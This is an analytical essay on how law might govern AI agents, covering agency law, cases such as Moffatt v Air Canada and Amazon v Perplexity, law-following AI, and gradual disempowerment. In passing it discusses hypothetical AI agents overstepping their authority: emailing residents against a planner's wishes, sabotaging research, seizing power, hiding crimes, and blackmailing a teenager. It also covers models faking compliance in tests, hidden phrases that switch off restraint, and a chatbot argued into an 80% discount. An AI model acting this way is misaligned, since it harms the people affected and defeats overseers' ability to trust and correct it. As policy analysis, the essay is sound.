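Deborah DeMott was the sole drafter of the *Restatement (Third)*. Her article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* is forthcoming in a Harvard law and technology journal. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reports that DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither. A legal agent must be a person who can owe duties and pay for losses, and software can do neither. On this view, the software's ability to work unsupervised makes no legal difference.

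DeMott also warns against taking the attractive parts of agency law and leaving the rest, because the terms lose their meaning without the rules around them. "Actual authority" usefully describes the café owner's $500 budget, but the Restatement pairs the term with rules under which an assistant who ignored the budget could be sued.

If the software is only a tool, the order is the owner's order. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform statute under which computer programs can form a contract even if no human looked at it. The owner is then roughly in the position of someone who meant to type 1 and typed 10. She can sometimes cancel if the dealer knew or should have known about the mistake, but otherwise the dealer can usually enforce the contract.

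| What happened before or after the $900 order | If agency rules apply | If the software is the owner's tool |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer knew nothing about the limit and had heard nothing from the owner | She does not owe the price | She probably owes it |
| The owner had told the dealer that this agent did her buying | She owes it | She probably owes it |
| The dealer knew about the $500 limit | She does not owe it | She can probably cancel |
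| The owner learned the price and kept using the grinder | She owes it | She owes it |

The two views differ only in the first row, and even there the gap may be small. An owner who gives an agent her shop login and her card has arguably told the dealer that orders from that account are hers. So the theoretical dispute matters less to sellers than its intensity suggests. Under the tool view, telling an agent to spend no more than $500 gives the user little protection against an innocent seller, so the limit should also be set on the payment card.

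DeMott would keep the doctrine of apparent authority even for programs that are tools. If a company holds a program out to the public as able to deal on its behalf, the doctrine could supply what she calls "anchor points for liability". Customers can't see the program's instructions, so they shouldn't lose out when it departs from them. Mik disagrees, arguing that if the program is the company's tool, the company is already liable for using it and apparent authority adds nothing. The doctrine also requires the customer to believe she is dealing with two parties, an agent and a principal, and Mik doubts that anyone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's site thinks of the bot as separate from Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works unseen in the background or when two AI agents deal with each other.

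*Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024, supports Mik on this point. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. According to another page of the website, the discount was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal treated the bot as part of the airline's website, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It did not need to find that the bot had authority. The decision is from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but there seems little reason to make a customer check one part of a website against another.

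Mik's first objection is persuasive for cases like Moffatt's. Apparent authority may still be useful where the customer behaved less innocently, because it depends on whether the customer's belief was reasonable. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. After arguing that long for such a large discount, the customer would have had good reason to wonder whether the business had agreed to it. A court could reach the same result under contract law by considering whether the customer knew that the offer was a mistake.

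Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the facts her agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Many users would dislike this rule, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. Suppose the café owner's agent reads 3,000 supplier emails and files away a notice that her heater is a fire risk. If the heater later injures a customer, the rule would treat the owner as having known about the risk, even though no human had opened the email.

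DeMott thinks that imputing an AI agent's knowledge to its principal would simplify litigation, because claimants wouldn't have to prove what happened inside an opaque system. She also counts the rule among the awkward consequences of treating AI systems as legal agents. Mik is wary of the rule because the doctrine developed for human knowledge, and the "knowledge" in a neural network's weights is difficult to extract. A narrower rule seems workable if it covers documents the agent opened while doing the principal's work, which a log can record, and excludes what the model absorbed in training.

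### Who enters a website when an agent does

In the summer of 2026, a federal appeals court faced a related question about Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

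Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. JOLT Digest explains that the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

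The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the Act. In the court's words, quoted by WSGR, "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers, with the help of the Assistant". The court found that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. It also rejected the argument that Perplexity used the Assistant as its own tool for getting in. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

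They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, and the case went back to the district court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that the result depended on how Perplexity had built the product, so a developer whose agent contacts a shop from the developer's own servers might lose. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw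 reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Like the principal limit, the decision focuses on the person using the software. But it settles only who entered, not whether a customer with permission to shop on Amazon may send an agent to do it. Applying the principal limit would require an answer to that second question. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore try to bar customers by contract from delegating their shopping, much as an airline ticket is valid only for the passenger it names.

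The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees problems with both answers. If the law backs every such term, people who don't check each site's rules before using it could accidentally incur serious liability. If it backs none, site owners lose a means of keeping out hostile traffic. He also asks where the ruling leaves users, because if the user is the one who acted, Amazon could sue the user. The principal limit has the same problem, because the human it keeps responsible is often the one least able to see what the software is doing.

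### When several people steer the same agent

The principal limit assumes that an agent has one identifiable principal, which *Agents Aren't Agents* questions. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions, and the user makes a request. Each of them shapes what the agent does, and the developers' instructions usually override the user's. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own agent for a flight under $300. The agent seems to be working for her, but in law she is closer to a customer dealing with the airline's employee.

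Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that "shadow principals" undermine the goals of agency law, and that lawyers should adapt the law's existing tools to AI agents instead of abandoning them. One way to do this would be to let the person who gives the task set the outer limit of the agent's authority, and allow everyone else only to narrow it. A developer could then stop its agent from buying knives for anybody. But the developer could not let the agent spend $900 when the user had allowed $500, or use the user's authority for the developer's own benefit.

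Agents that call on other agents need a similar rule. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software can't bear that responsibility, so whoever deployed the appointing agent has to bear it.

Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what goes wrong when people delegate, without claiming that AI agents are agents in the legal sense. The article also draws on the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what principals lose when the person doing the work knows things they don't. It focuses on unequal information, discretion and loyalty. All three could affect the café owner. Her agent has the price history and she doesn't, "a good grinder" leaves a lot to its judgement, and a dealer may be paying its developer.

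Kolt then argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for AI agents. The prospect of losing a bonus or a job keeps a human assistant careful but doesn't affect software. The owner can check four purchases a month but not four thousand, and the agent's explanations of them may be unreliable. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful about part of this because they think ordinary software design already addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines humans.

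In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), technology policy writer Dean Ball argues that judges should adapt agency law to AI agents one dispute at a time, perhaps in a new kind of court or arbitration system. He thinks nobody can design a complete legal framework from scratch because nobody can foresee the situations it will have to cover. Ball starts from the view that AI models are tools and that users are responsible for what the models do, including crimes committed on the user's behalf. He makes an exception for an agent that wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". Courts would determine that scope from the user agreement, the developer's instructions and the prompt.

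Ball's example is an agent that has to book a flight. It might use a travel website, or kidnap an airline executive's son and demand tickets as ransom. The kidnapping is obviously outside the job, and courts would have to decide the cases in between. Under Ball's rule, the owner would pay for a $900 grinder bought on a $500 budget, since that probably isn't a wild departure from the budget. If the agent bought a $90,000 delivery van, that would be a wild departure, and the developer might be liable.

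This seems the right way to treat disputes that are large and strange enough to reach a judge, but it works less well for small ones. Few café owners will sue over $400, and Moffatt's claim for a few hundred dollars took more than a year from the flights to the decision. Courts could go a long time without hearing about a fault that cost a hundred thousand users $400 each, unless a regulator or a class action collected the claims. Many companies try to rule out class actions in their user agreements.

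### Authorised acts in any number

All the rules in the Restatement apply to one act at a time. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed when it acted, and apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believed about a particular deal. A principal can set a limit on the total, such as $500 or one grinder, and an agent that goes over it exceeds its authority. But the principal chooses the limit, and she can set a very high one or none at all.

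Having to pay for an agent's purchases should make a principal careful about what she authorises. If her agent orders 2,000 grinders at $450 each, within her instructions, she owes $900,000. But many lawful acts cost the principal nothing. Suppose a man with a dripping tap tells his agent to ask every plumber in the city for a written quote. There are 600 of them, and each spends 20 minutes replying, which takes 200 hours in total. He could have written to any of them himself, he authorised every message, and the agent was loyal, obedient and careful. The law of agency gives none of the plumbers a claim against him.

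## The case for legal duties in place of limits on powers

The 600 plumbers had no claim because nobody had broken a rule. A different problem arises when the principal wants the agent to break one. A human assistant has no duty to obey a boss who tells him to forge an invoice, and he is personally liable if he does it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has legal duties of his own. Software has no such duties, so when an AI agent forges the invoice, only humans can be held liable, and only if someone discovers the forgery.

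The proposal for law-following AI would give AI agents legal duties and require developers to build agents that obey those duties, at least where the stakes are high. It would not cap the agents' powers.

### Loyalty without scruples

O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent that lacks this restraint an "AI henchman". It would obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't stop him, but it would break any law when its principal stood to gain more than he risked. It might also be a better accomplice than a human, because it would have no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence and could hide a crime even from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some people to want such agents, because every refusal denies the user something.

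In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry most about AI agents in government. Human officials who break the law risk prosecution, which an AI official would have no reason to fear. They imagine AI henchmen at the American tax authority that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

The longer article gives the example of a prisoner who needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the doses. By the time the prisoner reaches his lawyer, it is too late to prevent the damage. He can still sue the warden under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional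 rights, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf.

If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner gets nothing. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", and the agent is not one. The state has immunity, and the pharmacist acted in good faith on a forged note.

This is a good argument for doing something, but it supports the citizen limit at least as well as it supports legal duties. An ordinary person can't run a prison, so under the citizen limit the warden would have been human and the prisoner would have had someone to sue. A legal duty on the AI warden helps only if it stops the forgery. Otherwise, the prisoner still needs a defendant with money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let victims of federal AI henchmen sue the federal government, which would give prisoners in federal prisons such a defendant.

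They also consider banning or severely restricting government AI agents, but give three reasons for doubt. Agents could improve public services. Governments may need AI to oversee private AI systems that unaided humans can no longer evaluate. And a government that holds back may fall behind foreign rivals that don't. The second reason is a weak objection to the citizen limit, because an agent under that limit could still read another system's logs and warn an official about what it found. The other two are stronger, since a state whose agents both prepare and make decisions would probably work faster than one that waits for officials to sign off.

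### Duties for something that isn't a person

The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that an AI currently can't break the law, any more than a cow can, because no law applies to it.

O'Keefe and colleagues separate legal duties from legal rights. Young children have many rights and few duties, and an AI agent could be in the reverse position. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats the entity's actions as its own and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has any rights. The only historical case they mention of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They concede that once agents matter enough to the economy, people may be tempted to give them rights too.

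DeMott's view that AI agents are tools seems to rule out giving them legal duties, since tools don't have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that we should blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. But they argue that if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

One might object that a legal duty placed on an AI agent, like one placed on a knife, would really fall on its maker. The proposal does place duties on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, so it needs a reason to give the agent a duty as well. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, considers a "fictive" alternative, in which "the agent broke the law" is shorthand for "a human who did the same thing would have broken the law". This would be easier to adopt because it requires no new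 legal category.

O'Keefe prefers to give AI agents real duties, mainly because the comparison with a human may stop making sense. Agents might soon copy themselves, delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. A jury would struggle to say whether a human who did all this had been careless. Legislatures may also want rules that apply only to AI agents. No human could break such a rule, so the fictive test, which compares the agent with a human, would never reveal a breach. Some scholars also want users to be liable for their agents' wrongs as employers are for their employees'. An employer is liable in this way only if the employee had a duty and breached it.

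Many offences also depend on what the offender knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer this from an agent's instructions, training and written reasoning, much as they infer a human defendant's intent from the circumstances. Alternatively, a separate code for AI agents could drop the requirement of knowledge or intent, so an agent that obtained money by a false statement would break the rule whatever it "knew". The second option looks more useful to designers, who can test for false statements more easily than for intentions.

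Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law already holds some entities liable without treating them as legal persons. In Spain, a claimant can sue an investment fund or the community of owners in a block of flats in its own name, and a regulator can fine it. British authorised unit trusts, another kind of investment fund, work similarly. An AI agent could likewise have a tax number, a human representative, and money set aside for fines and damages. A regulator could approve it before use and suspend it afterwards.

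The comparison with an investment fund helps with compensation, because the prisoner could claim from the pool. It is less helpful on obedience, because humans manage a fund and a fine gives them a reason to obey the law. An agent has no such reason unless its developer has trained it to avoid fines, and then it would be something like a henchman that breaks the law when it can afford the fine.

### A warrant and a phone call

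The citizen limit and law-following AI sometimes conflict. Suppose a statute lets AI investigators apply for search warrants and gather evidence under them, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine. An agent accurately describes its evidence of a fraud to a judge, obtains a warrant, and copies only the files that the warrant covers. Law-following AI permits this, but the citizen limit forbids it, however careful the agent is, because only a public official can carry out a search warrant.

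Suppose another statute forbids AI agents to phone anyone without first saying that they are software. An agent phones a restaurant and books a table without saying so. Any adult may book a table without describing himself, so the citizen limit allows the call. A law-following agent would refuse to make it, because the statute forbids it. The fictive test would allow it, which is the weakness O'Keefe identified.

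A defender of the citizen limit can fairly say that it was never meant to replace other laws, and that the legislature could punish the person who sent the agent. But then most of the control over agents comes from ordinary legal duties, and the limit adds only the exclusion from public office.

### Getting a model to keep a duty

O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will do what they intend, so even an honest user who wants a law-abiding agent may not get one. Even if developers solved that problem, a dishonest user would get an agent that breaks the law when told to.

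They argue that the law is still a better standard to train agents on than values chosen by AI companies. In early 2024, Google's image generator Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, after Google tuned it to show a range of people. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their own politics into their products. Laws come from elected legislatures, people broadly agree on where to find them, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean, whereas nothing comparable settles disputes about ethics.

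Hernandez Delgado finds much of this persuasive but thinks it leaves out the hard part, getting a model to internalise any constraint at all. Choosing the law as the model's target doesn't ensure that the model will obey it when breaking it would serve some other goal, and in experiments models have ignored explicit prohibitions. An agent could also learn to appear law-abiding in tests and then behave differently in use, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". More encouragingly, the same paper reports that most of eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests for help with breaking the laws of war. But those requests were blatant, unlike a request to shade the figures in a grant application.

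O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that it is hard to be sure an agent follows the law as closely when unobserved as when observed, or that no secret phrase switches off its restraint. They propose that Congress fund government agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Hernandez Delgado replies that one test before release can't establish this, because some failures are rare and appear only in particular settings. Regulators would have to repeat the test whenever an agent's tools or surroundings changed, and monitor the agent between tests.

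AI companies have only partly adopted a duty for their models to obey the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to comply with applicable laws. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists "hard constraints", but *Superintelligence and Law* notes that obeying the law isn't among them.

This objection applies less to the citizen limit when the powers in question belong to public office. A court can stop an agent from issuing warrants by not giving it an account on the system that issues them. If the system is secure, this works regardless of what the agent has learned.

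Withholding special access does not prevent crimes that an ordinary person has the means to commit. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that joins an online chat about cryptocurrency and notices that a 16-year-old's $1,000 investment is now worth over $100,000. It buys data about him from brokers, fabricates humiliating pictures, and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90% of the money. The citizen limit forbids this because it is illegal for everyone, but the agent needed only a chat account, an email address and some purchased data, all of which an ordinary person may have. Preventing the crime would take an agent that refuses to commit it, or someone watching the agent closely enough to step in.

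### Vague laws and conflicting ones

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Suppose a city caps tenants' deposits at one month's rent. A landlord's agent that followed only the letter might charge the full deposit plus a "welcome fee" of the same amount. An agent that followed the spirit would not charge the fee, but it would have to work out what the cap was for. Hernandez Delgado thinks this brings back the disputes about values that the law was supposed to avoid.

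That seems overstated. A lawyer who thinks deposit caps are foolish can still explain what this one is meant to prevent, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to do this descriptive kind of ethical reasoning. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because courts usually settle unclear points after someone has acted, and an agent with 300 leases to draw up this afternoon can't wait for a ruling.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they would consider letting agents take some legal risks, though they leave open how much. It would make sense for the amount of risk allowed to depend on the possible harm, so that an agent could make its best guess about a late-payment fee but would have to ask a human before opening somebody's medical records.

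When laws conflict, an agent can often obey the stricter one. New York lets one party to a phone call record it, while California generally requires everyone's consent, so an agent that handles calls between the two states can ask for consent. Sometimes there is no stricter rule. The American embargo on Cuba covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and an EU regulation forbids companies in Europe to comply with that embargo without permission. An agent at a Spanish subsidiary would break EU law by refusing a Cuban order because of the embargo, and American law by accepting it. A human has to choose and take responsibility. The citizen limit doesn't help here, because "could lawfully do" leaves open which country's law applies.

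### Unjust laws

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. Hernandez Delgado adds that laws lag behind social change and can reflect the biases of dominant groups. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped a person escape from slavery risked a fine and six months in prison. An agent that followed that law would have refused to book the fugitive a train ticket. Limiting the agent to an ordinary citizen's powers would have had the same result, since citizens could not lawfully help either.

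A sympathiser could still have bought the ticket himself. This reply works as long as people can easily do things without an agent. *Superintelligence and Law* also raises the possibility of "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest offences. That could end civil disobedience, and people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before their case reached a court. But an agent can follow the law without enforcing it, so the agent that refused to book the ticket would not have to report the person who asked.

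The two rules differ more sharply over officials. Suppose a new government passes a statute that ends housing benefit for an unpopular minority, and the courts uphold it. Law-following agents could process every cancellation overnight, because the order is legal. Legal duties protect people from officials who break the law, but do little against a government that changes the law first. The citizen limit would at least require human officials to sign the cancellations, and some might protest, work slowly or resign.

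O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the law to be the only constraint on agents. They leave room for moral reasoning, so an agent could refuse to cancel the benefits on ethical grounds. But somebody would have to decide which ethical grounds count, and a main reason for using the law was to avoid that decision.

### Whether liability for owners would be enough

A simpler approach would leave agents without duties and hold their owners liable. If developers could make agents do what their owners want, owners who faced large fines would want law-abiding agents and get them. The police could also use AI to help catch owners who preferred agents that would break the law for them. Legislators would not need to create a new kind of legal actor.

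Punishing owners for their agents' crimes assumes that developers have learned to control agents, but law-following AI needs much the same control. If an agent ignores its owner's wishes, there is little reason to expect it to obey a statute. So the disagreement is mainly about agents that work as intended, and whether it is better to punish their owners after a crime or to have the agents refuse to commit it.

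Refusal has the advantage when crimes are hard to detect. An owner who is unlikely to be caught has little reason to ask how his agent got such good results, and the agent may be better than a human at covering its tracks. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect reliable refusal to reduce the need for policing, because authorities who could trust private agents to obey the law would have less reason to search people's accounts for evidence of what the agents had done.

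In government, liability is even weaker because of immunities like the one in the prison example. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that public servants should refuse illegal orders rather than treat damages as the price of breaking the law.

However, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept much of the objection as it applies to private agents. They have no strong view on how the law should regulate these agents, and they think police and civil courts can provide a significant safeguard. Owner liability may well be enough for a shopping agent with a low spending limit on its card, but it clearly isn't enough for an AI prison warden, because the prisoner can't sue the state that owns it.

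### Citizens who help unasked

An agent could obey every one of these rules and still watch a disaster unfold without mentioning it. In Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026), Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that AI systems should help without being asked, even if this makes them slightly less helpful to the user. They compare this to a lorry driver who stops at a car crash although it will delay his journey, and a city planner who, while designing a housing development, warns of a flood risk that nobody had asked about. They expect the combined effect to be enormous once AI systems run research organisations and advise on political strategy.

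To keep companies from using such habits to spread their own values, the essay proposes that they stick to uncontroversial causes, which excludes widening or restricting access to abortion, and publish what they have trained their systems to do. It also warns that an AI that cares about good outcomes might seize power to bring them about. It therefore recommends training AIs to have modest habits, such as pointing out large risks, rather than broad goals such as human flourishing. These habits would operate only in situations that called for them, and would rank below honesty, human control and obedience to the law. The essay acknowledges that an AI with such narrow habits might fail to help in an unforeseen situation.

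A habit of helping society could also make an AI's behavior harder for investigators to interpret. They would normally take sabotage of a research project as strong evidence that an AI is dangerous, but an AI with this habit might have sabotaged the project because it judged the research harmful. Forethought would deal with this by prohibiting sabotage outright, and perhaps by leaving such habits out of the systems that AI companies use for their own research.

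A reader commented on Forethought's newsletter that the essay's examples describe a good neighbour or community member. The reader added that an AI is "not a member of the public", so training it to engage in politics seems a bad idea. Someone replied, agreeing that "good community member" was the better phrase.

The reader has a point. Citizens vote, serve on juries and campaign for changes in the law, and they have to live with the results. An agent that campaigned for its own flood policy would be taking part in politics without voting, serving on juries or living with the results. But stopping at a car crash doesn't require citizenship. The essay's main proposal still holds under the other name.

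The essay uses "citizen" as a standard of conduct, describing how a decent agent would use whatever freedom it has. The citizen limit uses the word to limit authority, and its ordinary citizen may be selfish and never help anybody. If the city planner uses an agent, the essay's standard implies that the agent should mention the flood risk. The citizen limit allows the agent to mention it, as anyone may, but doesn't require it to. The limit also bars the agent from refusing planning permission for the development, however good its intentions, because refusing permission requires a public office.

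Helping unasked fits less easily with the principal limit. The agent can tell the planner about the flood risk, because a sensible assistant would assume the planner wants to know. If the planner ignores the warning and the agent emails the future residents, it is acting without authority and perhaps revealing confidential plans. Some people would admire a human assistant who did that, but OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from adopting the enforcement of law or morality as a goal on their own initiative, and it lists whistleblowing as an example.

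## The case that ordinary powers are already too much

The agent that emailed the future residents needed no public office. Anyone may write to strangers, buy land, hire staff, lobby a council, publish a newspaper or sue. If capable agents can gain control of a town or an industry by doing these things well, the citizen limit withholds only the powers of public office, which they need least.

Nobody seems to have made this argument explicitly against the citizen limit. Its main parts come from work on how societies might gradually stop needing people. Some evidence also comes from the history of business corporations and private security guards, which have held roughly the powers of an individual.

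### Buying a town

Suppose a property company uses AI agents in a seaside town with 9,000 homes, of which about 400 come up for sale each year. The agents bid on every one within minutes, and after ten years the company owns 2,500. They also sign the local builders to exclusive contracts, run the only local news site, send the council well-argued comments on every draft of its housing plan, and sue a residents' group over a leaflet. The agents never issue a permit or a fine, and any adult may lawfully do each of these things, provided the lawsuit has some basis.

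The best reason for drawing the line at public power was that most ordinary acts need someone else's consent. Every seller in the town consents and gets a good price, but that does not protect the tenants. In the first year, a tenant who dislikes the company can rent from someone else, but by the tenth year the company owns most of the rental homes, and a tenant who refuses its terms has to leave town.

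A rich company could have done all this with human staff. It would have needed perhaps 200 buyers, lawyers, reporters and lobbyists, and some would have quit or told a national newspaper what they were working on. Agents remove most of that cost and risk, but buying 2,500 houses at £300,000 each would still take £750 million. So the worry is mainly about wealthy principals, unless the agents can earn the money too. The example doesn't require an agent that wants power for itself, which is the kind that formal accounts of power-seeking describe.

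### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it, whereas the company in the town has a plan.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

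In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A worker can buy a coffee because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. If AI systems do the work for less, most income no longer goes to workers. Businesses then have less reason to make what workers want, and strikes give workers less leverage.

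States also need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police officers and soldiers. Police officers and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Political scientists call a country that lives on income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Its government depends less on taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly.

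AI systems can displace human workers without anyone breaking a law. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. Employers must cover minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules for human workers but face few such costs for AI systems. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Companies that gain from the change can then lobby for laws that speed it up, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion.

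The obvious remedies can make things worse elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can still buy things, but they then depend for their living on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough.

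The weakest step is the one from "not needed for work" to "ignored". Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway's government still answers to its voters despite its oil wealth, though the country was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969. These cases suggest that deliberate control, such as voting, can by itself do a good deal to keep a government responsive. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, and that people still count Norway's votes and staff its courts. Nobody has tested elections in a country where software does most of that work. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper gives no way to tell how fast it would work or how much voting would slow it.

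The citizen limit would block part of it, because tax offices, courts and police forces would keep human officials, some of whom could refuse an order. But the limit would not affect the accountants, so the state could still come to depend on AI profits for revenue even with humans in every office. And if the officials were signing an agent's drafts at a rate of one a minute, they would be a weaker check than their job titles suggest.

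### A personal agent for everybody

One response is to give each person an AI agent that works for that person alone. The paper on gradual disempowerment recommends developing such agents. Kulveit, its lead author, argues in a later essay, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), that these agents would help a little but not solve the problem.

Corporations and states pursue goals too. For illustration, the essay supposes that humans hold 60% of the world's ability to act, corporations 20% and states 20%. If everyone gets a personal agent, it would be hard to explain why corporations and states had none, since companies build the technology. If they do have agents, theirs will probably be stronger, because they can spend more on computing.

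Kulveit thinks AI would widen the advantage that a large company already has over a customer who sues it, which is that it can afford better lawyers. At present people have to do the company's thinking, so on many questions it can do no better than the cleverest person it assigns to them, and the customer may be just as clever. Once both sides use AI, the company can use a more expensive model than the customer's and run it for as long as it likes.

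Coordination widens the gap between companies and individuals. Even if the law limited companies to the same model as everyone else, a company could run many copies that share information and follow one plan, while a million personal agents would serve a million people who want different things. Companies also have more to gain than individuals from moving their thinking onto computers, because they now lose a lot of information between departments.

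How much the stronger model matters probably depends on the dispute. Jake Moffatt beat Air Canada in a dispute over a few hundred dollars because the facts were simple and the tribunal was cheap, and a better model would not have given the airline a better case. A tenant negotiating a ten-year lease with many clauses has more to lose from being outthought. Kulveit admits that the outcome isn't clear and calls for a theory of how bargains turn out when one side can think harder. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems of different strengths negotiated with each other, but cut them to almost nothing for lack of funding.

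The essay concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, in addition to personal agents. The citizen limit helps somewhat by reserving that state's offices for humans. But it limits the tenant's agent and the landlord's agent equally, so it does nothing about the difference between them.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested part of the coordination argument. It compared two arrangements, one in which each user had a separate agent and one in which a single agent served all the users. It tested up to five leading models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In every scenario, the users shared something that could not satisfy them all.

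In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies meter usage, but the budget was 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers each wanted a fix merged before a release deadline, but there was time for only some of the fixes. The third setting was a fully booked clinic, where seeing an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. In the fourth, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and the test was whether the final order respected one user's specific request, such as having only a side dish.

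The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, when the separate agents could send each other messages.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
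| Release deadline | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | Telling the agents the release manager's priorities (about 97%) |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter instructions on booking (95.3%) |
| Group order or trip | One user's request respected | Roughly half the single agent's rate | Roughly twice the separate agents' rate | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

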